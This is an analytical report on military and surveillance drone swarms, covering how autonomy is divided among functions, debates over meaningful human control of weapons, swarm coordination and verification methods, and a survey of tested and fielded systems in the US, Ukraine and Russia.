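# Military and Surveillance Swarms: Autonomy, Human Control and Ethical Guidelines

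## What swarms, autonomy and human control mean

A swarm is a group of robots, most often drones, that share information and adjust to one another to carry out a task without anyone steering each one. Armed forces want swarms because they let one person direct many machines, whether to search ground, patrol a perimeter or attack. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations to debate weapons that select their own targets. Swarms complicate that debate because a person can at least try to follow everything one machine does, but software has to take over much of the work when there are fifty.

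Take a small mission. An army suspects that a truck carrying a rocket launcher stands somewhere in twenty square kilometres of farmland and woods. One operator sends ten drones to find it, and some of the drones carry a small warhead. Before the mission ends, a person or a piece of software has to settle all of the following:

- which ground to search, during which hours, and whether a drone may leave it;
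- what to look for, which means turning "rocket launcher" into a shape, size or heat pattern that a sensor can pick up (a *target profile*);
- how to divide the ground among ten drones;
- how each drone avoids trees, power lines and the other nine;
- which drone takes over a strip when another crashes or runs low on battery;
- whether a shape under the tree line fits the profile closely enough to count as a detection;
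- whether to send another drone for a second look;
- what to show the operator and what to discard;
- whether the object really is the launcher, whether the army may lawfully attack it, and who is standing nearby;
- whether to report it, follow it or attack it;
- which drone attacks, and when;
- whether to break off if a tractor pulls up in the last seconds;
- what each drone does if the radio link to the operator fails;
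- when to stop.

A machine "decides" any of these only in the sense that its software turns sensor readings into an action, using rules that people wrote or a training process produced. The operator does not make all the remaining decisions. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes military decisions as a chain in which each decision narrows the next. An analyst who nominates one target and passes over others limits the commander's choices. Somebody else probably gave our operator the search area and the description of the launcher.

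### Swarms, salvos, piloted fleets and light shows

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's working definition is a system of several robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". Experts also disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others requiring at least forty.

A group of drones is a swarm if the drones work out among themselves, in flight, how to divide the ground, fill a gap and choose which one acts. The methods range from a lead drone that hands out tasks to simple rules whose combined effect nobody programmed into any single drone, which engineers call emergent behaviour. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a set of 103 tiny drones that drop from a canister in the back of an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed, because the drones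 set their paths as they flew, so the planners had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead.

A *salvo* is many weapons launched together that do not coordinate with one another. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones on a 1,700-kilometre flight to Israel, among them the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven craft with a warhead in its nose. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, crews load a Shahed's route before launch, and the drones could not change course in response to what happened around them. People had therefore made almost every decision on the list before take-off. The decisions that depend on seeing the ground, such as whether to take a second look or break off, were not made at all. Strategists sometimes call this a "rudimentary swarm", according to the magazine, and Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, prefers "proto-swarm",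 but "salvo" is plainer. The model of drone does not determine whether an attack is a salvo or a swarm, since some of the Shaheds that Russia uses have reportedly carried communication equipment.

In a remotely piloted fleet, people steer the machines one by one. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, fits this description imperfectly. Operators remotely flew 117 quadcopters, which had been hidden in sheds on trucks, at bombers parked on Russian air bases. If the signal lagged or failed, software trained on images of the bombers took over and completed the strike. By the test of coordination, Spiderweb was a piloted fleet with an autonomous fallback, since Scientific American's account doesn't describe the drones exchanging information with one another. The magazine treats the ability to find a target without a pilot as the point where a mass launch becomes something more, and it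 may be right.

Drone light shows that follow a script are not swarms, although they look more coordinated than any of these. When Intel flew 1,218 drones in formation at the 2018 Winter Olympics, an external computer commanded each drone along a path that people had planned in advance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate the display's decision-making autonomy at zero. By contrast, four bombs dropped together in a 2021 US Air Force trial, part of a programme called Golden Horde, were a swarm because they communicated to divide the targets among themselves.

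Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that it is hard to tell a true swarm from a large group of non-cooperating robots without knowing the algorithms. A video of many drones flying together is therefore weak evidence that a manufacturer or an army has a swarm, as it claims.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

A Shahed on a preloaded route flies for hours with nobody at the controls, but people chose where it would hit. The Spiderweb drones had human pilots, but software could still carry out the final strike. Autonomy is therefore better judged function by function, because a single label for the whole machine hides which decisions people make. In the ten-drone search, each drone may navigate and keep its distance on its own while a person chooses what to attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe this kind of split, in which an operator picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and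 the software then assigns the attack to a drone according to distance and payload. One design method that Verbruggen surveys makes the split explicit by having engineers write down every step of the targeting process and assign each to a person or a machine.

Hayir's *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* distinguishes definitions based on how a weapon interacts with people, how complex its technology is, or what functions it performs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, looks at functions and singles out two *critical functions*: selecting a target and using force against it. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) gives an older, longer version of the ICRC's list: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Drones that only find and follow the launcher perform two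 critical functions under the older list, but none under the shorter one until a person or software selects the launcher as the target.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention. Negotiators dispute the exact wording. Swarms and autonomous weapons overlap only in part, because an unarmed search swarm is not a weapon and a single ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles may count as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC says armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. It lists swarm development among the trends that could erode those limits.

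The ICRC has also urged diplomats to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and to leave aside autonomy in movement or navigation. This sensibly keeps ordinary autopilots out of a weapons treaty. In a swarm, though, navigation is harder to separate from target selection, because where the ten drones fly determines which trucks anyone sees. Verbruggen similarly notes that intelligence from an unarmed swarm can lead to a deadly strike.

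### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement is usually described using three positions. A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each action, and *on the loop* when they watch and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when no one can intervene in time. These positions, too, apply to individual functions. For example, the operator of our ten drones is out of the loop for collision avoidance, which is uncontroversial.

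For the attack itself the shorthand is too coarse. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, use a finer scale, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Applied to the search, it looks like this:

| Level | Division of work | In the ten-drone search | Loop position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator spots the launcher on video and orders a strike | In |
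| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The screen shows three vehicles and the operator picks one | In |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The screen shows one vehicle and waits for a yes | In |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | A drone begins its dive and the operator has until impact to stop it | On |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The operator launches the drones and learns the result later | Out |

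The label "in the loop" covers three quite different jobs, and even within level 3 it covers very different situations. One operator might get a grey thumbnail, the word "launcher", a match score of 91 per cent and ten seconds before the next prompt. Another might get live video from two drones, a map showing a farmhouse eighty metres from the truck, the features that triggered the match, and time to send a third drone around the back. Both must approve the attack, but only the second has the information and time to judge it.

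Roff wrote the 2016 briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* with Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. It takes as a premise that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise any substantive control.

An operator's power to refuse an attack needs the same scrutiny. The operator can reject attacks that the software proposes, but cannot consider an ambulance that the software cropped out of the picture. A refusal also has little effect if a second drone finds the same truck a minute later and the prompt keeps returning until a tired operator approves the attack. The operator's position in the loop may also change during the flight. A Spiderweb pilot whose signal dropped went from steering the drone to having no say in the strike. A supervisor can also lose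 control when there is too little time to act. The ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes being on the loop as supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate. If a drone dives for six seconds and the operator needs eight to make sense of the picture, the operator cannot intervene in time.

A person who can refuse also needs grounds for refusing. The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, supplies three:

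- *Distinction*: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- *Proportionality*: attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.
- *Precautions*: those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care, and all feasible steps, to spare civilians.

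In the search, distinction depends on whether the truck is a launcher or a farm vehicle, and proportionality depends on who is in the farmhouse. Precautions include taking a second look and keeping the option to break off the attack.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is now the dominant phrase in the debate, but talk of "human control" over weapons is older. UNIDIR credits the longer phrase to Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The phrase appeared in the group's *Killer Robots* (2013). According to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the group released the paper on 23 April that year while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

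The paper was a reply to the British government, which had told parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, its defence ministry had described a mission very like ours in a doctrine note. An unmanned aircraft searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It considered this legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war, though it expected the engineering to be difficult and costly.

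Article 36 recognised that the promise and the doctrine could both stand if "human control" were defined loosely enough. It argued that somebody always sets some limits on a mission, and that this alone is not sufficient. It also wanted the people responsible to have adequate information about the area, the object and the likely effects, a person to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible to answer for the outcome. This control had to apply to *individual attacks*, which is a demanding condition for swarms. An operator who approves strikes on "any launcher in this area" may have authorised one attack or ten. Roff and Moyes hold that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human order, but they concede that the law does not specify how far apart in space and time the targets of a single attack can be.

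Many states welcomed the phrase at the UN talks of May 2014, while others wanted it developed further. According to UNIDIR, it appealed partly because diplomats could use it whatever their technical knowledge, and because it named an aim they might share. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit its "constructive ambiguity". States that would not consider a ban could still discuss human control, and nobody had to settle first where automation ends and autonomy begins. Treaties in this field already use vague terms. UNIDIR points out that they prohibit "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

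The drawback was that states could agree on the words and little else. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the requirement, as it stood in 2019, little more than an "empty box". UNIDIR had already noticed that people were replacing the words "over individual attacks" with other objects of control. In the case of the ten drones, a government that means control over the *weapon* can point to thorough testing and a boundary on the map, while one that means control over each *attack* needs a person to examine every truck before a drone strikes it. Verbruggen reports that Russia objected even to the open wording as politicising the talks, and the United States objected to it as divisive.

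## How a swarm reaches decisions and how its errors spread

If the ten drones had no warheads and only had to find one truck in twenty square kilometres, with nobody steering each drone, something would still have to determine which drone goes where. Engineers have several standard methods for this and often combine them in one system. The methods differ in where a person's instruction enters the process and in how much an operator can know before launch.

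### Ways to share out a search

With a *central planner*, one computer collects every drone's position and battery level, divides the area into ten strips and sends each drone a route. The operator gives the computer a boundary, a deadline or a list of places to search first, and can review the whole plan before any drone takes off. This is about the most predictable way to control a group of robots, but every drone depends on one computer and on the radio links to it. Verbruggen adds that central planning requires heavy computation and relays commands slowly, and that many roboticists would not call the result a swarm.

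A *leader with followers* needs less planning. One drone flies a route and the other nine hold set positions beside it, like people combing a field in a line. The operator directs only the leader and knows the formation's shape and roughly what ground it will cover. But the followers copy the leader's mistakes. If the leader's satellite positioning is off by 200 metres, all ten drones search the wrong strip. The designers also have to decide beforehand what the followers do if the leader crashes.

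Under *local rules*, nobody hands out positions. Each drone reacts only to the few drones near it, and three classic rules are enough to produce something like a flock of starlings:

- *separation*: steer away from neighbours that are too close;
- *alignment*: match the neighbours' average speed and heading;
- *cohesion*: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

Each rule produces a small correction to the drone's velocity. The software multiplies each correction by a weight and adds the results. For a search, engineers would raise the weight on separation so that the group spreads out. If the weight is too high, the drones lose radio contact with one another, and if it is too low, several drones film the same area. People therefore direct the swarm by setting the weights. They can also direct it through the drones' surroundings. Verbruggen describes virtual beacons that direct part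 of a swarm and virtual "pheromones" that mark ground as worth exploring or not. According to Verbruggen, engineers mostly fix the weights during development because the effect of changing them is hard to predict. An operator can predict the group's general behavior, but not the paths the drones will take.

*Repeated averaging* is useful when the drones need one shared figure, such as the truck's position. Each drone starts with its own estimate and, in every round, replaces it with the average of that estimate and those of the drones it receives signals from. For example, three drones might fly in a line, with the outer two each exchanging signals only with the middle one. The outer drones estimate that the truck is 100 metres from a bridge, while the middle one, which has a misaligned camera, estimates 400. After one round the figures are 250, 200 and 250, after two they are 225, 233 and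 225, and they settle at about 229. A plain average would be 200, but the middle drone's estimate has more weight because two drones receive it. If an outer drone had the misaligned camera instead, the group would settle at about 186.

Other weightings remove that distortion, though the bad reading still shifts the average. As long as the radio network holds together, the operator can know in advance that the drones will agree, but predicting the value they will agree on requires knowing every estimate and which drones receive data from which others. If one drone's figure never updates, either because a person has fixed it to insert an instruction or because a sensor is stuck, the other drones' figures will drift until they match it.

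In an *auction*, each drone bids the amount of some resource it would need for a task, such as minutes of flight, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose drone A is two minutes from the northern strip and three from the southern one, while drone B is three minutes from the north and nine from the south. If the northern strip is auctioned first, A wins it and B has to take the south, for a combined flight time of eleven minutes. Swapping the assignments would reduce the total to six. Auctions that let drones swap tasks afterwards recover some of this lost time but require more messages.

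The operator directs the swarm through the list of tasks and the formula that sets each drone's bid. An operator who wants the woods searched early can adjust the formula so that drones bid lower for the woods. The operator knows the rule exactly and could work out the first winners from the starting positions, but an hour later, with batteries half empty and one drone down, that is no longer practical. A drone whose battery gauge reads too high will underbid and win strips that it cannot finish.

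### Why testing one drone is not enough

An engineer can test a single drone to check that it holds altitude, reads its camera and stays inside a boundary. A few properties of the group follow from such tests. For example, if no drone can leave the search area, ten of them can't either. But most of what an operator cares about, such as whether the drones leave a gap between strips or stay within radio range, depends on where all of them are at the same moment, and an engineer can't check that by testing one drone.

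*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) examines Alpha, a navigation method meant to keep robots within radio range of one another. Each robot goes straight ahead. If it loses contact with another robot and has too few contacts left, it turns round. If it regains a contact, it turns in a random direction. An engineer could test these rules on one robot by having somebody switch a radio on and off, but the group can still fail to stay together when every robot follows them. In a run with three robots on a five-by-five grid, all three end up moving south forever and one of them never rejoins the others.

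It is no easier to work out which individual rules would produce a desired group behaviour. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that programmers often develop swarm software by trial and error.

### What simulations, proofs and flights can show

Engineers can cheaply repeat a simulation thousands of times, but they can't easily see what it leaves out. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, ran one task in two simulators and then on real robots. Five wheeled robots wandered around a model cloakroom 3.7 metres square, looking for carriers to take to a drop-off zone. A safety rule barred them from the space in front of the fire exit. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and, because of the cost, only five with the real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

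The robots broke the rule at every level. The team treats this agreement as grounds for confidence in the finding, but the result was fairly predictable, since the robots moved at random without the exit beacon proposed as a remedy. The difference between the detailed simulator and the real arena is more informative. On average, a robot was in the forbidden space for 46 seconds in the simulator and 73 in the arena. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in the simulator and 44 in the arena. Five trials are too few to measure the difference well, but the real robots ran code taken directly from the detailed simulator, and anyone who had relied on that simulator would have been too optimistic.

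*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof instead of sample runs. One form of it, *model checking*, checks every state that a simplified model of the swarm can reach for violations of the requirement. Antuña and colleagues used it to find the run in which a robot gets lost, which even a thousand simulations without a failure could not have ruled out. The software also lists the steps that lead to the failure.

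The number of possible states makes a swarm difficult to check. In a model of Alpha on an eight-by-eight grid, a robot can occupy any of 64 cells, face four ways and have two motion settings, which makes 512 combinations. Three robots have 512³, or about 134 million, and four have 69 billion. Many of these never occur, but the checker still has to handle the growth. Antuña and colleagues reduced the work by recording positions relative to one robot, so that a group heading north counts as the same state as that group rotated to head east. This cut one check of three robots from almost ten hours to seven minutes.

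Some proofs hold for a swarm of any size. If all members follow the same template, there may be a *cutoff*, a number of members for which checking a property is enough to prove it for any number. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a technique for finding the cutoff. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) addresses requirements such as "never two agents in the restricted area" without fixing the number of agents in advance. This matters because swarms lose members during operation.

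All these proofs are about the model, however, so if the model assumes that every message arrives, the proof does too. The cloakroom team also built a formal model, but took its probabilities from the simulators, so that model could not be used to find anything the simulators had left out.

Flying real drones exposes such omissions, but few researchers do it. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) reviewed 330 conference papers on swarms from a five-year period for *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent involved more than three drones. In their own trial, they ordered eight quadcopters to fly to the same point above a field. About twice a second, each drone computed a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box to the others. A drone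 braked if it received a box that overlapped its own.

The software detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. Only about 60 per cent of the expected messages arrived during the flights, a problem the simulator could not have shown because it assumed ideal communications. Based on processing power alone, the method could have handled 3,968 drones, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail long before that.

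This is good evidence, and better than most of the field has. But even if the 140 attempts were fully independent trials, a record of no failures is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence also comes from one mission, in which the avoiding action was to stop and hover and no opponent was jamming the radios.

### Emergence as a promise and a control problem

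The interactions that make a swarm hard to test also make it attractive. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025), a study of military robotics by a media scholar at Paderborn University, examines this tension in American strategy papers, doctrine, think-tank reports, manufacturers' statements and robotics research. The promise in these documents is that simple machines with simple rules will adapt to losses and surprises without waiting for orders, but the worry is that nobody can predict how they will adapt. A study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that it would be hard to know in advance whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

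Hälterlein argues that designers who copy the adaptability of natural swarms also copy the risk, and that engineering cannot remove one without the other. Armed forces therefore try to manage the risk. Engineers adjust the rules of individual robots, and commanders set the mission and leave its execution to the swarm. If they interfere too much, the swarm stops adapting, and if they interfere too little, it may work against the mission. Hälterlein calls this governing at the "edge of chaos", a term from the science of complex systems.

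This attitude predates the drones. Major John Schmitt, who led the revision of the US Marine Corps' command manual in the 1990s, told a conference that the aim was to keep an organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'". John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who promoted swarming as a tactic in a 2000 study for the think tank RAND, were more careful, writing that someone must keep an overall view of the battle.

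Hälterlein's argument is persuasive as an account of how armed forces think about swarms, but it has less support as a claim about what engineers can and can't control, because its evidence comes from documents rather than trials. It also applies to only some of the methods above, since Hälterlein uses "swarm" only for self-organised groups, which excludes groups directed by a central planner.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for arguing that a swarm is safe, even though nobody programs the group's behaviour directly. It notes that existing robot safety standards deal with individual robots and do not cover behaviour that arises at the level of the group, and it proposes numerical requirements for the group. In the cloakroom example, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. When a tenth of the robots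 lose all communication, the number standing still must rise by less than 10 per cent. Developers then test the swarm against these limits under fault conditions.

The two sides disagree mainly about what anyone needs to predict. Hälterlein is right that nobody can say where each member of a self-organised swarm will be in ten minutes. But the braking software of Phillips and colleagues limits unpredictable behaviour without this prediction. It calculates everywhere each drone could be and stops a drone if those regions overlap. This worked outdoors, in wind, with 40 per cent of the messages missing, so unpredictability does not rule out control in general.

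But the engineers' limits hold only under the conditions they list. The cloakroom requirements assume a dry, smooth floor and people who carry devices that give the robots their location. A search area in a war offers neither, and an enemy will look for conditions the engineers did not list. The evidence for AERoS is also thin. It consists only of a review by one safety expert and a simulation of a room four metres square. The method also works best for things that are easy to measure, such as the distance between drones, and it is much harder to measure whether a swarm has searched the woods properly.

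### How errors spread

Suppose that each drone examines one ordinary object and has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for the truck, and that the drones' errors are independent. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Ten drones will produce at least one false detection in about 10 per cent of searches. A hundred drones with the same individual error rate will do so in about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

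One remedy is to have three drones examine the same object and report it only if all three agree. If each drone is wrong 1 time in 100 and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about an object is 1 in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

But the three drones probably run the same software, trained on the same images. A hay trailer under a tarpaulin that fools one of them will tend to fool the others. If half of each drone's errors are shared in this way, then in 0.5 per cent of cases all three are wrong together, and the vote filters out only the rest. The error falls to about 1 in 200. More voters don't help:

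| Drones that must agree | Chance of a false report if errors are independent | Chance if half of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 200 |

If each drone has error rate *p* and a share *s* of its errors is common to all the drones, the probability that *k* drones wrongly agree is roughly *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)ᵏ. The second term shrinks quickly as *k* grows, but the first does not change. Measuring one drone's accuracy does not show how many of its errors are shared, so a developer would have to show several drones the same difficult objects and count how often they fail together.

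Requiring more drones to agree that they have found a truck reduces false alarms, but it also means the swarm misses more real trucks. If each drone recognises a real truck 90 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, three drones will all recognise it only 73 per cent of the time.

Phillips and colleagues also assume independence, though less obviously. They calculate that if a drone broadcasts its box five times before a possible collision, and each message has a 40 per cent chance of getting lost, at least one will arrive 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). That is correct if the losses are unrelated, but a hill between two drones can block all five messages.

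Communication among the drones can also spread one drone's error to the others. Suppose drone A mistakes the hay trailer for the truck and broadcasts a sighting. Drone B relays the message, and drone C, which receives both, counts two sightings. Or the software sends B for a second look, but A's report has already lowered the match score B needs to confirm the sighting. In either case, the operator sees apparent corroboration that comes from a single mistaken sighting. In the second case, B has also left its own strip, so the real truck may be in an area that no drone is searching.

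AERoS describes the general pattern as a failure in one robot that spreads through its neighbours and becomes a hazard for the whole swarm, but notes that in practice the sequence is hard to separate into distinct events and causes. One simple remedy is to tag each report with the drone that made the original observation, so that relayed copies don't count as new evidence. Another is to withhold A's assessment from B until B has examined the object from another side, preferably with a different kind of sensor, because a heat camera and an ordinary camera are less likely to make the same mistakes.

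## What tested and fielded swarms decide without a person

No army or company appears to have published a full record of the decisions in a mission like the ten-drone search and who made each one. The public evidence consists of announcements, videos and press reports that each cover part of a mission. The table compares ten cases on the same questions, with "not stated" where the published accounts don't include the answer.

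| Case | Machines | Who chose the target | What the machines decided | Could a person stop them? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix test, US, 2016 | 103 small drones | No targets reported | Formation, and how to adjust when drones joined or left | Not stated | The Pentagon |
| Gaza, Israel, 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Press reports |
| Final OFFSET experiment, US, 2021 | Over 300 air and ground platforms | Not stated; commanders assigned tactics | How to carry out each tactic | Not stated | The agency that ran it |
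| Swarmer, Ukraine, reported 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Operator, though possibly only by zone | Which bomber attacks, and when | Yes, but orders go out once a minute | Manufacturer and one officer |
| Pasika, Ukraine, 2026 | Not stated | Operator | Route to an area and circling there | Not stated once a strike begins | Manufacturer and one drone operator |
| V2U, Russia, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Whether to take over a target that the drone ahead missed | Not stated | One magazine |
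| Camp Blanding, US, January 2026 | 3 or 4 drones | Operator | Navigation, spacing and final approach | Not stated | Manufacturer and a Pentagon official |
| Maryland farm, US, August 2026 | 5 quadcopters | Operator, down to the point of impact | How to follow the target over the last 200 metres | Not stated | A reporter on the spot |
| British Army trials, 2026 | 8 drones | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A defence ministry laboratory |
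| Lasar's Group, Ukraine, 2026 | Up to 5 bombers | Pilot | Route to and from the target | Pilot lines up each strike | Press report |

In every account that describes how a target was chosen, a person chose the target, or at least the area and the kind of target, and software handled movement, spacing and timing. But most of these accounts come from people who were selling the system or had paid for it.

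### Perdix, OFFSET and Gaza

In October 2016 three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration* describes a leaderless group that adjusted its formation as drones joined or dropped out. William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, called the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making". An operator still set the mission and, according to FlightGlobal, could predict how the swarm would behave. Roper stressed that people would always be in the loop on future battlefields, but the test couldn't show this, because the Pentagon reported no targets for anyone to approve.

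DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the last experiment of its OFFSET programme in 2021 at a training site in Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Commanders used virtual-reality displays, tablets and phones to assign tactics to air and ground robots, and algorithms turned the tactics into movements. The aim was to let infantry units use swarms of 250 drones or more, according to *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021). DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts the total at more than 300 platforms. That figure combines two contractors' fleets, and virtual robots took part alongside the real ones. The announcement doesn't give the number of real robots that moved at the same time, so it is safer to treat 300 as the size of the fleet than of a swarm.

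The press often describes Israel's 2021 operation in Gaza as the first use of a swarm in combat. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that the Israeli army used the drones to track down Hamas groups firing rockets, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) also qualifies its account with "reportedly". Outsiders cannot tell whether the drones were a swarm without knowing how they communicated.

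### Small teams in Ukraine

The most detailed account of a swarm in combat is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal article on software made by the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes it at length. On a common mission, a unit sends one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs against a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the other two, and the drones decide among themselves which one releases its bombs and when. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight.

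According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the Journal's report, the software chooses a bomber based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they register the target as destroyed. The crew is an operator, a planner and a navigator, so a typical mission of this "one operator" system involves three people and three drones.

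It is less clear who selects the trench. A person selects it if the operator sees it on the scout's video and then orders the strike, but the software selects it if the operator orders the drones beforehand to attack any position they find in the zone. The Journal's wording, a command to engage "when it is spotted", allows both readings. DeepLearning.AI's summary supports human selection, because in that account the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the video.

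According to the same summary, the operator can also abort a mission but, to avoid enemy interference, can transmit only once a minute. If a medic climbs into the trench one second after a transmission, the operator has to wait 59 seconds to send the abort order. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres per second (an illustrative speed) covers almost 900 metres. Unless the system has an emergency channel that nobody has described, the operator can call off an attack early in the approach but not near the end.

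*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, believes a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but not with a swarm. He compares swarm attacks to a "kill box", an area in which forces may attack freely. Ten drones receive an order to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a marked area, and whoever gives the order must make sure no civilians are inside, as with rocket artillery. Kupriienko says such a system does not decide on its own, because it follows priorities that people set in advance.

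His denial is hard to accept, because a drone that finds a tank and attacks it has selected and engaged a target in the ICRC's sense. The person who drew the box never chose that tank. The artillery comparison may settle who is responsible, but the drone still made the selection. Kupriienko presented the kill box as an imagined scenario, so it isn't evidence that Ukrainian units have used the software that way.

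Two other Ukrainian systems leave fewer decisions to the machines. With Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, drones fly themselves to a preset area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator orders them to strike targets that the operator has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud credits Pasika with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones, according to The Straits Times. In an interview reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, its makers call it a "human-centered coordination layer" and deny that it is an autonomous swarm.

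Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bombers, assigns up to five of them to one pilot. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that the target may lie 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Route-planning software handles the transit, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. Because the time saved is in transit, the pilot can still give each attack about as much attention as an ordinary drone pilot would, provided the bombers don't all arrive at once.

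### Russian systems

The Russian V2U attack drone coordinates with its neighbours much more simply. According to The Straits Times, each drone's wings are a different colour, which fixes its place in a queue. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. A queue that works by sight has no radio link for an enemy to jam, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. The leader-and-followers method has the same weakness. The article cites no source and doesn't explain who ranks the targets or whether the drones find them unaided.

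Russian manufacturers claim much more. A representative of NPO Kaysant told the state news agency TASS that one operator can fly five of its Artemida-10 drones simultaneously, although combat trials were still to come (www1.ru, *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator*, 2026). According to an earlier www1.ru report (2026), another manufacturer's system lets one operator control ten strike drones that patrol an area, divide the targets they find among themselves and "guarantee their destruction". If this is accurate, the system is among the most autonomous in this record. But no weapon guarantees destruction, and neither report cites anyone outside the companies who has checked the claims.

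### Auterion's tests in the United States

The American company Auterion sells Nemyx, swarm software that runs on each drone. According to a second interview that MEXC reposted, each drone sends the others its location, the target it is heading for and confirmation that it is still working, so that another can take over if it is lost.

In January 2026, one operator used Auterion's Nemyx software to attack inflatable tanks with live explosives at Camp Blanding, Florida. Three drones destroyed three targets, according to the company's announcement of 19 January (Auterion, 2026). Many reports of the test, including some from February, are based on that announcement. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, spacing and the final approach.

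DefenseScoop dates the test to 8 January, while Auterion gives the 13th, and counts four drones, with one leading the other three to their targets. The leader may have been an unarmed guide that Auterion left out of its count. A defence official asked by DefenseScoop about AI did not specify whether or how the drones had used it. Auterion called the test a "global first", though Swarmer's users had by then reported about a year of attacks on Russian positions. It also called the setting "contested", though the targets were a column of balloons in Florida.

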